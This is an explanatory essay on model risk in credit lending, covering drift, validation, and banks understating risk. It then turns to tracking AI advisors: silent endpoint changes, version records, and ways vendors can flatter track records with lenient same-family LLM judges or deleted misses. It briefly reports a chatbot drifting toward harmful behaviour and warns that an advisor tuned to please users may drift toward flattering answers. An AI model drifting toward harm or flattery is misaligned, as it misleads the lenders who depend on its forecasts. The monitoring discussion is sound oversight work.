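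Suppose a lender's model sorts applicants into three risk groups, with PDs of 1%, 2% and 4.5%. When the analysts built it, 50% of applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, so the average PD was 2%. The lender then starts taking applications through a price comparison website, and the shares become 35%, 30% and 35%, which raises the average PD to about 2.5%. If the model's PDs are still right for each group, it will correctly forecast about 25 defaults per 1,000 loans instead of 20, even though the mix has changed. But applicants from a comparison site may differ from the old ones in ways the model doesn't measure, so the lender has a reason to check whether the PDs are still right.

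The pandemic weakened the link between job loss, an input to credit models, and default, the outcome they predict. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, and a model based on earlier recessions would have forecast a wave of defaults. But the government sent households relief payments and raised unemployment benefits, many lenders let borrowers pause their payments, and credit card delinquencies fell. A lender that refitted its model on data from those months would have given job loss too little weight for the period after the relief ended.

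The model itself changes if, for example, a software update feeds it monthly income where it expects annual income. The applicants and their true chances of default are the same, but the model's predicted probabilities of default (PDs) jump. In their old guidance, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve wanted banks to log every change to a model's code and let only approved people make changes.

A lender can't always tell from the results whether it has attracted different customers or the same kind of customer has become riskier. Either could explain twelve defaults among 100 customers when the model forecast five, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes a change in measurement that looks like a change in customers. In its example, a model treats more than two credit enquiries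 in two months as a sign of high risk, and a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer gains an enquiry, so some now look riskier although nobody's finances have changed.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly watch for a changed mix with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each bin (here, each risk group) with the share at the time the analysts built the model:

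PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. A bin that grows gives two positive factors and a bin that shrinks gives two negative ones, so every change adds to the total. For the lender above:

| Risk group | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0535 |
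| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.0839 |

The total is about 0.14. By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one means the bank may have to rebuild the model. This lender should therefore investigate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the cut-offs to a 1994 example by Lewis, who named the index. The paper criticizes them for ignoring sample size and for corresponding to no particular size of shift.

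Small samples can produce a high PSI by chance. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 applicants in ten equal bins, with no change in the population, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of them. When they simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in about 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure of the index, which is a little harsh, since a true value of 0.1 is only at the bottom of the range for investigation. Still, it makes no sense for a small lender to rebuild its model over a shift that a large one would ignore.

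An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem, because it can flag small shifts. If nothing has changed, the number of applicants times the PSI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With three bins and 1,000 applicants, any PSI above about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level. A shift from 50/30/20 to 47/30/23 would be significant, even though it raises the average PD only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

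Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank chooses beforehand, such as five percentage points. In the example, a shift within that tolerance could change the average PD by at most 0.175 points. Managers can decide whether a change of that size matters, which is much harder to do with a PSI of 0.14.

None of these tests uses outcomes. If a recession doubles every borrower's chance of default while the shares stay at 50/30/20, the PSI is zero and the lender gets 40 defaults per 1,000 loans instead of 20. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a model for collecting overdue debts can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce customers' ability to pay. A low PSI is therefore weak evidence that a model still works. Early-warning measures such as missed first payments can shorten the wait for better evidence.

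### What a bank does about drift

A bank with a drifting model can recalibrate it, add a judgemental overlay, restrict its use or redevelop it. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC leave the choice to each bank's policy.

Recalibration corrects the level of the probabilities. Suppose borrowers with a PD of 2% default at a rate of 4%. Their odds of default were 0.02/0.98 under the model and 0.04/0.96 in reality, which is 2.04 times as high. A simple recalibration multiplies everyone's odds by 2.04, so a PD of 10% becomes 18.5%. The ranking of borrowers stays the same, so recalibration helps only if the model still ranks them well.

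An overlay is a manual adjustment to the model's output. In spring 2020, a lender might have added two percentage points to every restaurant's PD because no past data covered a lockdown. Overlays are quick to apply and suit a cause that is expected to be temporary, but they are hard to test and easy to leave in place. In examination procedures from October 2025, before SR 26-2, the FDIC told examiners to check whether management relied on large overlays and whether it had documented reasons for them. In its 2011 text, the OCC also warned that cautious adjustments can become a substitute for improving the model.

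Overlays also complicate a track record. If the lender stores only the adjusted PDs, nobody can later tell whether the model or the staff's adjustments made them accurate, so the lender needs to keep both the original and adjusted figures.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's 2011 letter also listed restricting a model's use and relying on other models as possible responses. A restriction makes sense if the errors come from one group, such as the self-employed drivers in the earlier example. The lender could assess them by hand and keep the model for salaried borrowers. If the ranking has deteriorated or the link has changed permanently, the remedy is to redevelop the model with new variables or a new structure. Redevelopment is the slowest response, and the result is in effect a new model with no record.

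### Old and new versions on the same outcomes

Before a bank replaces a model with a repaired version, it can run the two side by side in a test called parallel outcomes analysis. Both versions assess each applicant, but only the old one affects decisions. If the bank instead compared the old version's results for 2025 with the new version's for 2026, a better economy could make the new version look like an improvement.

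Suppose the old version gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 2% and the new version gives the same borrowers 4%. Their Brier scores are equal if exactly 30 borrowers default, and the new version scores better only if more than 30 do. If 40 default, the new version scores 0.0384 and the old one 0.0388. The gap looks small because most of each score comes from variation in outcomes that no forecaster can remove. The gap is also inconclusive, because if the true rate were 3%, at which neither version is better, 40 or more defaults would still occur about 4% of the time, and more often if defaults were correlated.

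The bank needs the old version only until it has collected and stored both sets of forecasts. It can then wait a year for the outcomes, even if the old version no longer exists. This is useful for tracking AI advisors, because customers usually can't keep a provider's old model running.

### AI advisors that change under the same name

Most customers reach an AI model through an endpoint, an address on a company's servers where their software sends questions. The model name may stay the same for a year while the company changes what runs under it.

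In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they compared adjacent batches of 24 responses and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, if changes came at random, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one.

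The researchers detected no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints but about 2.2 a year on those of Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change, and two declined to share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so the figures show how often outputs changed but not whether the advice got worse.

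A later test used prompts for which a model's two most likely next words are almost tied, because even a slight change to the model then alters which word is more likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that this test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. According to its public changelog, the host Together AI caused one of these changes on 29 January by redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. A customer who identified the advisor only by the old name would have combined the two models' results in one track record. Hourly checks of this kind cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

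Behaviour can change in ways that matter more than a shift in a few probabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Faults can have similar effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that routing errors in August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface.

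Chishti and colleagues also ran a small test on seven Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its checks one day and failed one the next, and they suspected a silent change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

The experiment that found a well-known fall in GPT-4's coding results between March and June 2023 compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. The fall is therefore a poor example of silent change, though people often cite it as one.

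The model is only one part of an AI advisor. The provider or the customer also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every question. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Tools and search indexes also change. An advisor that looks up a borrower's industry in March and again in June may find different articles and give a different PD, even if the model is the same.

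An advisor can also drift when nobody changes it. A language model is trained on text up to a cutoff date, and it has information about later events only if a user or a search tool supplies it. Without that information, a lending advisor with a January cutoff would still use January's interest rates in December. The pandemic example involved the same changed link, but here the model's information has a known end date.

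To measure how ageing knowledge affects accuracy, a tester can group forecasts by the number of months between the model's training cutoff and the outcome. The comparison is fair only among outcomes after the cutoff, because the model may remember earlier ones. A sharp drop in accuracy at the cutoff may show only that the model can no longer rely on memory, whereas a continuing decline over the following months suggests its knowledge is ageing. Some months also produce harder questions than others, so the tester needs to compare the model with a benchmark, such as a newer model or a market price, on the same questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, suits this purpose because it keeps adding new questions.

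### What an inventory entry has to fix

Banks keep an inventory of their models. In the FDIC's 2025 procedures, an entry may include the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the dates of its last update and last validation, and the names of its developers, owners and validators. The FDIC also told examiners to check whether the bank kept earlier versions and had defined which changes were material enough to require a new validation. SR 26-2 is much vaguer and calls only for enough information to understand the risks.

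The OCC's 2011 text contained a rule that fits AI advisors well. If a variation of a model needed its own validation, the bank was to list it as a separate model and cross-reference it with the others. An AI advisor can vary in more ways than a PD formula, so its entry has to cover more:

| Part of the advisor | What the entry should record |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, host, exact dated version and training cutoff |
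| Instructions | Full system prompt and the wording of the question |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, degree of randomness and answer format |
| Tools and search | Tool versions, search provider and the documents found for each forecast |
| Later adjustments | Overlays, rounding and any averaging of several answers |
| Service dates | First and last day on which this exact combination was in use |

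Wording and settings can have large effects on a model's answers. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 18 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, sometimes asking whether the model approved of an action and sometimes whether it opposed it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, the form of the question had an effect of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Loan decisions may be less sensitive to wording than moral dilemmas, but a lender that asks "should we approve?" in one branch and "should we decline?" in another shouldn't assume that both branches are using the same advisor.

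The customer can't fill in every row. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may reassess an AI system after a material change. That works only if the bank knows about the change, and the redirected Mistral model shows that a model's name is not enough to detect one. The entry therefore also needs the advisor's answers to a fixed set of test questions, which the customer asks again at regular intervals.

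*RADE* (2026) gives a simple statistic for comparing the answers:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request, g is the outcome a version chooses, such as approving a loan or referring it to a person, and D is the share of requests on which the versions differ. If two versions give different yes-or-no answers on 24 of 200 loan files, D is 12%. Some disagreement is normal because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for two older models. Even at a 7% rate, 24 or more disagreements would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the lender should conclude that the advisor has changed, though D doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

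### How much of a record a successor inherits

An advisor with a long forecast horizon may have no record until after it is retired. If a version is in service for nine months and forecasts defaults a year ahead, the first complete outcomes arrive three months after it is withdrawn. By then customers can no longer use that version, and the one they are using has no record yet.

A bank that redevelops a probability-of-default (PD) model can partly fill this gap by backtesting the new formula on old loans. This is much less reliable with a language model, because the outcomes may fall before the successor's training cutoff and so may be in its training data.

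Crediting a new model version with its predecessor's whole record would be too generous. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on five benchmarks of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 expected from chance, and 19 of the 40 scores fell. These benchmarks don't measure forecasting, but the results give little reason to assume that a newer version is at least as good as the old one.

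Giving it nothing would waste evidence, because successive versions often share training data, methods and most of their system prompt. One way to find a middle course is to ask how many forecasts of its own the successor would need to provide as much information as the old record does. Let h be the old version's hit rate, n its number of independent resolved forecasts, and τ the standard deviation of the change in hit rate from one version to the next. Then:

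inherited forecasts = h(1 − h) / ( h(1 − h)/n + τ² )

The first term in the denominator is the uncertainty about the old version, which shrinks as its record grows. The second is the uncertainty about what the update did, and a longer record doesn't reduce it. With a hit rate of 70% and the sample sizes from the earlier vendor example:

| Typical change between versions (τ) | Old record of 136 | Old record of 534 | Unlimited old record |
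|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 108 | 265 | 525 |
| 5 points | 52 | 73 | 84 |
| 10 points | 18 | 20 | 21 |

If changes are normally distributed, an average move of 8 points corresponds to a τ of about 10. At that level, 534 old forecasts are worth about 20 new ones, and perfect knowledge of the old version would be worth only 21. Forecasting accuracy may well be steadier than the trust benchmarks, in which case the higher rows apply. Choosing the right row requires records from several successive versions, which is a good reason to keep the records of retired ones.

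For small updates, D limits how much accuracy can have changed, and it can be calculated before any outcomes are known. On yes-or-no questions, the hit rates of two versions can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If a provider changes a few words of the system prompt and the answers differ on 3% of questions, accuracy on the whole set has changed by at most three points. A customer could reasonably continue the same record after such a change and note the date. At 12%, the limit is too loose to help much, and the new version should get its own entry, with the old record next to it.

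The customer can then start a parallel outcomes analysis by putting every open question to both versions before the old one disappears. Suppose the 200 loan files are current and the question is whether each borrower will default. The 176 files on which the versions agree can't show which has the better hit rate. On each of the other 24, exactly one version will be right. The new version must be right on at least 17 of those to be significantly better at the 5% level, so the test may well miss a modest improvement.

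The rule for whether a new version inherits the old one's record has to be set before anyone sees the results, just as a pass mark does. Otherwise a vendor could call an update minor when the old record is good and an entirely new model when it is bad. Listing every predecessor's record next to the current one, including those of versions the vendor withdrew early, makes this harder.

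## Independent validation and who keeps the record

A rule about which records a new version inherits works only if the person applying it doesn't benefit from the answer. Banks face the same conflict of interest with their own models. The analysts who built a PD model want the bank to use it, and the managers who lend with it tend to prefer low PDs, which allow more loans and require less capital. US supervisors therefore want effective challenge to come from people who neither built the model nor lend with it.

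### Expertise, independence and standing

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies make expertise, independence and standing the three conditions of effective challenge, and a reviewer needs all three. The analyst who built the lender's probability-of-default model knows it best but has a reason not to find faults. A colleague from the legal department has no such reason but may not notice that the data don't include a recession. A junior statistician may notice, but the head of lending can overrule them.

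In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that effective challenge of a bank's models depends on competence, incentives and influence. "Incentives" is arguably a better word than "independence" because it covers pay. The agencies wanted banks to tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. A validator whose bonus rises with lending profits has a conflict of interest, regardless of who they report to.

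This is also why the agencies wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", though separate reporting lines could support it. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent person reviewed their work critically and added further tests. The evidence of independence was what reviewers had found, what managers had done about it, and whether reviews had led the bank to change models or limit their use.

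One bank's validators might report directly to the board but approve sixty models in a row without asking for a change. Another bank's validators might share a manager with the developers but block two models and send back five in two years. The second group is less independent on paper but probably challenges models more effectively. Counting changes can also mislead, because good developers leave less to find and validators who know that someone is counting can raise trivial objections. Reading a few of the validation reports would help tell these cases apart.

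People who use a model challenge it as well, but selectively. The 2011 text warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Loan officers will complain when the model gives a good customer a PD of 12%, but few will complain about a PD that is too low, because it lets them make the loan. If developers acted only on complaints, PDs would drift downwards. An AI advisor whose developer adjusts it to please its users could drift in the same way.

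### From receiving a model to restricting its use

A validator starts with the documentation, which should let someone who has never seen the model understand how it works and where it is weak. The developer can answer questions, but the agencies warned against relying on the developer alone. A careful validator reruns the code on the original data to see whether it produces the same coefficients, then checks whether the borrowers in those data resemble the bank's current ones.

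The validator then tests how the model behaves. In a sensitivity test, the validator changes an input slightly and watches the output. If a 1% rise in income moves a borrower's probability of default (PD) from 2% to 6%, something is probably wrong. Changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions, and testing extreme cases, such as a borrower with no income and no debts, can show where the model stops making sense. The validator also compares the PDs with those of another model and, once outcomes exist, with actual defaults.

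The validator then reports the findings and needs the authority to raise them with the developer's superiors. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was to keep a model with significant faults out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until the faults were fixed. If they were too deep to fix, the bank was to reject the model. The lender, for example, might limit the model to salaried borrowers and loans below $50,000. Risk-control staff had the authority to impose such limits and checked that the business kept to them.

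They could also let a model run before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with safeguards such as a deadline. SR 26-2 similarly allows this for an urgent business need, and suggests that the bank warn the people concerned and either limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely. Validation probably becomes a formality most easily under these exceptions, because a model that already earns money is hard to withdraw.

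Validators need checking too. Under the 2011 text, internal audit did this by assessing whether they had the skills, standing and incentives to report what they found. Auditors who had done some of the validation themselves were not to take part in that assessment.

### When the vendor keeps the code

A bank that rents a model from a vendor often can't see its code. The Federal Reserve and OCC still expected the bank to validate its own use of the model. They expected the vendor to explain the design, supply test results and state where the model might not work. The vendor was also expected to keep comparing the model's outputs with outcomes and share the results with clients. The bank would make up for the missing code with sensitivity tests and benchmarks, which only require sending inputs and reading outputs.

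For example, the lender could send 500 old loan files to the closed model, then send them again with income raised by 10%, and once more with the employer's name removed. It could also compare the answers with the default probabilities from its old model and have someone read the files where the two disagree most. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both may rely on the same data or the same mistaken assumption.

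The bank also needs data on its own borrowers' outcomes. A vendor may have an accurate record of 500,000 loans at other lenders, in which 2% of the borrowers with a PD of 2% defaulted. If the bank's customers are mostly seasonal workers, 4% of those with the same PD may default, and the vendor's record would not show this.

Sharma (2026) notes in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that many banks now depend on a few AI providers, so one fault could affect all of them at once. No single bank can solve this problem. This dependence also makes benchmarks harder to find, since another product may run on the same underlying model.

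### What banks reported when capital depended on it

Several studies have tested whether banks' estimates change when a low estimate benefits the bank. The cleanest evidence comes from Germany, where from 2007 large banks could use their own PDs to set their capital requirements. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a firm could therefore have a loan from one bank whose capital requirement depended on the firm's PD and a loan from another bank whose requirement did not. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of defaulting within a year.

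*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared such pairs using loans of at least €1.5 million from 45 banks between 2008 and 2012. For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22% to 29% lower where the capital requirement depended on them. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise that requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The low PDs were also wrong. Where capital depended on PDs, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year. Where capital did not depend on them, PDs averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on those loans, about 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the others, which suggests they knew about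 the risk. The interest figures are less certain because the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its probability of default (PD) did not change significantly. But the PDs of loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than those of loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Banks could have produced this gap without falsifying any numbers, for example by lending more to firms whose risk their models underestimated.

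Banks had to show that they had used each of these models for at least three years, supervisors examined it before approval, and the bank had to validate it every year. The approved models ranked borrowers slightly better than the others, so a check of discrimination alone would have favoured them. A backtest might not have caught the error either. Under the test for correlated defaults described earlier, with an asset correlation of 0.12, a large portfolio with a PD of 1.8% fails only if more than about 5.2% of borrowers default in a year, so a default rate of 3% would pass. The bias became visible when someone compared estimates of the same firm from banks with different incentives.

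US evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used supervisory data to compare fifteen banks' PDs for 14,870 large loans from 2010 to 2013, each made jointly by several banks. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, by up to one percentage point, and the pattern held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the interest rate on the loans, which suggests that they contained less information.

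On average, only 2.4 of the banks in the study reported on each loan, so the benchmark median was often just the average of two estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found wide gaps among nine large US banks too, but only a few set their PDs systematically higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information. A gap between two banks is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it matches their incentives, as it did in Plosser and Santos's data.

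*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks' overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. Their trading VaR figures were therefore too high in the calm years and far too low in the crisis.

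A sudden crisis could explain that pattern without any bias. The researchers therefore looked at each bank's equity capital at the start of a quarter, allowing for differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them. A fall in capital of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the average number. They also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank just above it has already incurred much of the penalty for leaving the green zone, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. These banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. Some of that difference could come from bad models that stayed bad, but the link between capital and exceptions remained after the researchers controlled for earlier exceptions.

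### The London Whale

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 shows how validation can fail inside a single bank. A trading group in its Chief Investment Office had built up such large positions in credit derivatives that other traders called one of its members, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. In January 2012 the office's VaR was above its limit and had helped push the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model for the office, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

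In January 2013, JPMorgan's own task force described how the model was approved. The analyst who developed the model had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Halving the changes made markets look half as volatile, which lowered VaR.

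The bank had a separate model review group with formal authority to reject the model. Staff in the Chief Investment Office pressed the group to hurry, and it approved the model after limited backtesting and despite known operational problems. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The model was only part of the failure, since the portfolio also broke other risk limits hundreds of times in early 2012 and managers did little about it.

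JPMorgan's validation group was independent on paper, but it appears to have lacked the standing to make the traders wait, and perhaps the curiosity to ask why the new figure was half the old one. A parallel run on past data should have raised that question. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes the same danger in AI governance today and compares it with Enron's risk committee, which was not designed to challenge anyone. It proposes testing whether a bank has auditable evidence that people follow its policies. That is a good start, but evidence of compliance would not have caught the problem with the German PDs, because those banks appear to have followed the approval procedure.

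### Can a bank validate generative AI?

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so US banks now have to decide for themselves whether to validate it. Banks disagreed about this even under SR 11-7. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks classified Microsoft Copilot and similar products as productivity tools, so they could deploy them without validation, but Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated generative AI by default.

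The unnamed head of AI at another large bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many products. Validating one is difficult because nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data, the same question can produce different answers, and the model has no single purpose to judge it against. Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But he wants banks to classify both the underlying system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment. He also wants a person to review outputs and staff to use a library of approved prompts. He says that testing supports his proposal but has kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

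The best answer to the unnamed executive is that a bank can validate a particular use. The 2011 guidance already set a similar expectation for banks with vendor models. For example, the task "Estimate the one-year PD of a small business from its loan file" has a defined input, output and horizon. The lender can run each file several times to see how much the answers vary, change one fact at a time, compare the PDs with its old model's, and later check them against actual defaults.

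However, validating an assistant for one use doesn't validate it for others. A bank might reasonably decide that an assistant that drafts emails needs little validation, but a loan officer can ask the same assistant for a borrower's probability of default. Sharma's prompt library would help because it defines the uses the bank has tested. The bank would also need logs to detect when staff go beyond those uses.

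### Who logs, who resolves, who scores and who pays

The German banks computed their own PDs, recorded their own loan losses and gained from low figures in both. An AI vendor that publishes its own hit rate is in a similar position. Four jobs need to be assigned, and the vendor is a poor choice for most of them:

| Job | Danger if the vendor does it | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Logging the forecast | Entries go missing or change | The customer's software, when the answer arrives |
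| Resolving the outcome | Doubtful cases count as hits | Payment records, or a person who can't see the forecast |
| Computing the score | The vendor picks a flattering measure afterwards | Anyone, from the full log and a formula fixed beforehand |
| Paying the checker | A harsh checker loses the contract | A group of customers, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result |

Resolution, or deciding which outcome to record, involves some choice even for loans, since a bank can delay a default by extending the loan before the payment is 90 days late. This is easy to overlook because outcomes seem like facts. Behn and colleagues report that after the ECB reviewed the assets of 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to raise their provisions for losses on corporate loans by about €3 billion. A track record based on the banks' earlier loss figures would have looked too good.

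Customers aren't neutral either. The manager who chose an advisor wants the purchase to look wise, while a customer disputing fees may want the advice to look bad. A log that both sides can read but neither can edit addresses part of this problem. The two sides could also name a third person in advance to judge doubtful outcomes.

### Ways to flatter a record

The vendor in the backtesting example claims a hit rate of 70% when the true figure is 60%. The vendor could reach 70% without improving the advisor.

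One way is to add easy questions. If the advisor is right 95% of the time on questions such as whether a large, profitable company will survive the month, and these make up 30% of the record, the overall hit rate rises to about 70%. The customer can prevent this by choosing the questions, or by scoring the advisor against a benchmark on the same questions.

Deleting misses works faster. Of 136 forecasts, the advisor should get about 82 right and 54 wrong. Deleting 19 of the misses lifts the hit rate to 70%, and nothing in the remaining 117 entries looks odd. Numbering every forecast in sequence would show which ones were deleted. The customer could then count each missing entry as a miss, as the Basel rules do for missing trading days.

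A vendor has no need to delete failed forecasts if they are worded too vaguely to be proved wrong. "This borrower may come under pressure" is right if the borrower defaults and not clearly wrong if they repay. A forecast needs a probability, a date and a named source for determining the outcome. A simple check is to give the wording to two people who know what happened but not what the vendor claims, and see whether they agree on whether the forecast was right.

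A vendor can also run several systems and publish only the best result. In the earlier test, a 60% advisor had about a 20% chance of passing as a 70% one. If the vendor enters ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 90%. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, which lowers this figure, but the customer can't correct for the selection without knowing how many versions the vendor ran.

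Unlike PDs, free-text advice needs somebody to decide whether it was right. Vendors may use another language model as the judge. Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers and 40 are wrong. A judge that accepts all the correct answers and misses a tenth of the errors would report 64% correct. A judge from the same model family that shares half of the advisor's errors would accept 20 wrong answers and report 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but an upward bias is plausible because related models often learn from the same data. A judge from another developer should help, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. It's safer to have people check a random sample of the verdicts, and to use recorded outcomes wherever they exist.

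### Time-stamped commitments and Foresight Arena

A cryptographic commitment lets a forecaster prove when they made a forecast without showing it to anyone at the time. The forecaster adds a long random number, called a salt, to the forecast and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The forecaster publishes the code and later reveals the forecast and the salt, so anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. Without the salt, an observer could hash every possible probability and see which one matched.

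Commitments prevent forecasters from editing their forecasts later, but not from publishing them selectively. A forecaster answering ten yes-or-no questions could commit to all 1,024 combinations of answers and reveal only the one that turned out to be correct. The register therefore has to show every commitment a forecaster made, including those never revealed.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public competition built on these ideas. Each round has about seven questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. AI agents commit to their forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards. The commitments, forecasts and scores go on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. The system reads outcomes from Polymarket's own settlement contracts, so the organisers don't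 resolve questions themselves.

Besides the Brier score, the system computes an Alpha Score:

α = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

A positive Alpha Score means the agent beat the market on the same questions. Comparing the agent with the market removes most of the reward for easy questions. An agent that copies the market on events with a true probability of 98% gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.02, but its Alpha Score is zero.

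The drawback is that real differences are small and take a long time to detect. For agents that differ from the market by 15 percentage points on each question, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 independent forecasts, or 50 rounds, are enough to detect an edge of 0.02 with 80% probability. That edge is large, because even if such an agent gave exactly the true probability every time, its expected edge would be only 0.0225. Detecting an edge of 0.005 would take 5,567 forecasts, or 796 rounds. Choosing the most heavily traded questions probably increases the number of rounds needed, because in many weeks several of them will concern the same event, so the forecasts won't be independent.

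Foresight Arena addresses some of the problems above by giving all the agents in a round the same questions, preventing anyone from quietly editing a forecast, and letting anyone recompute the scores. But any blockchain address can register as an agent, so a developer could register twenty agents and advertise the luckiest, despite the limit of one entry per agent per round. The claim that agents' records can't be selectively reported is therefore too strong. Readers also can't tell from an agent's name whether the developer has changed the model behind it.

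The leaderboard in the April 2026 paper comes from a simulation that uses the names of real AI models only as placeholders, so it is evidence about the scoring method and not about any model's skill. Even in the simulation, no agent beat the market by a statistically significant margin after 50 rounds.

The design also works only for questions that a public market can settle. A lender can't put its customers' loan files on a public ledger, and no market trades on whether a particular café will repay. The lender could still publish a daily hash of its private forecast log, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the log.

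### Outside audits of AI developers

An outside audit of an AI developer can spare a lender the work of keeping a track record only if the auditor examines outcomes. An audit of safety procedures doesn't have to include them.

An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed all its safety procedures without looking at any resolved forecasts. A lender would still have to count its own defaults to find out whether 2% of the borrowers with a PD of 2% default.

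## The records AI forecasters have so far

AI forecasters have public records of resolved forecasts, mostly about politics, economics and world events. Published results usually compare a system's accuracy with that of experts, a crowd or a market price. This is benchmarking, and it can mislead in the same ways as it does in banks.

### What a rival estimate can show

Suppose the lender's model gives a group of restaurants a 2% probability of default, and a credit bureau's model gives them 5%. The gap is a reason to investigate before any of the loans fall due, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong. If both models return 2%, the agreement is only limited reassurance, because both models may contain the same mistake.

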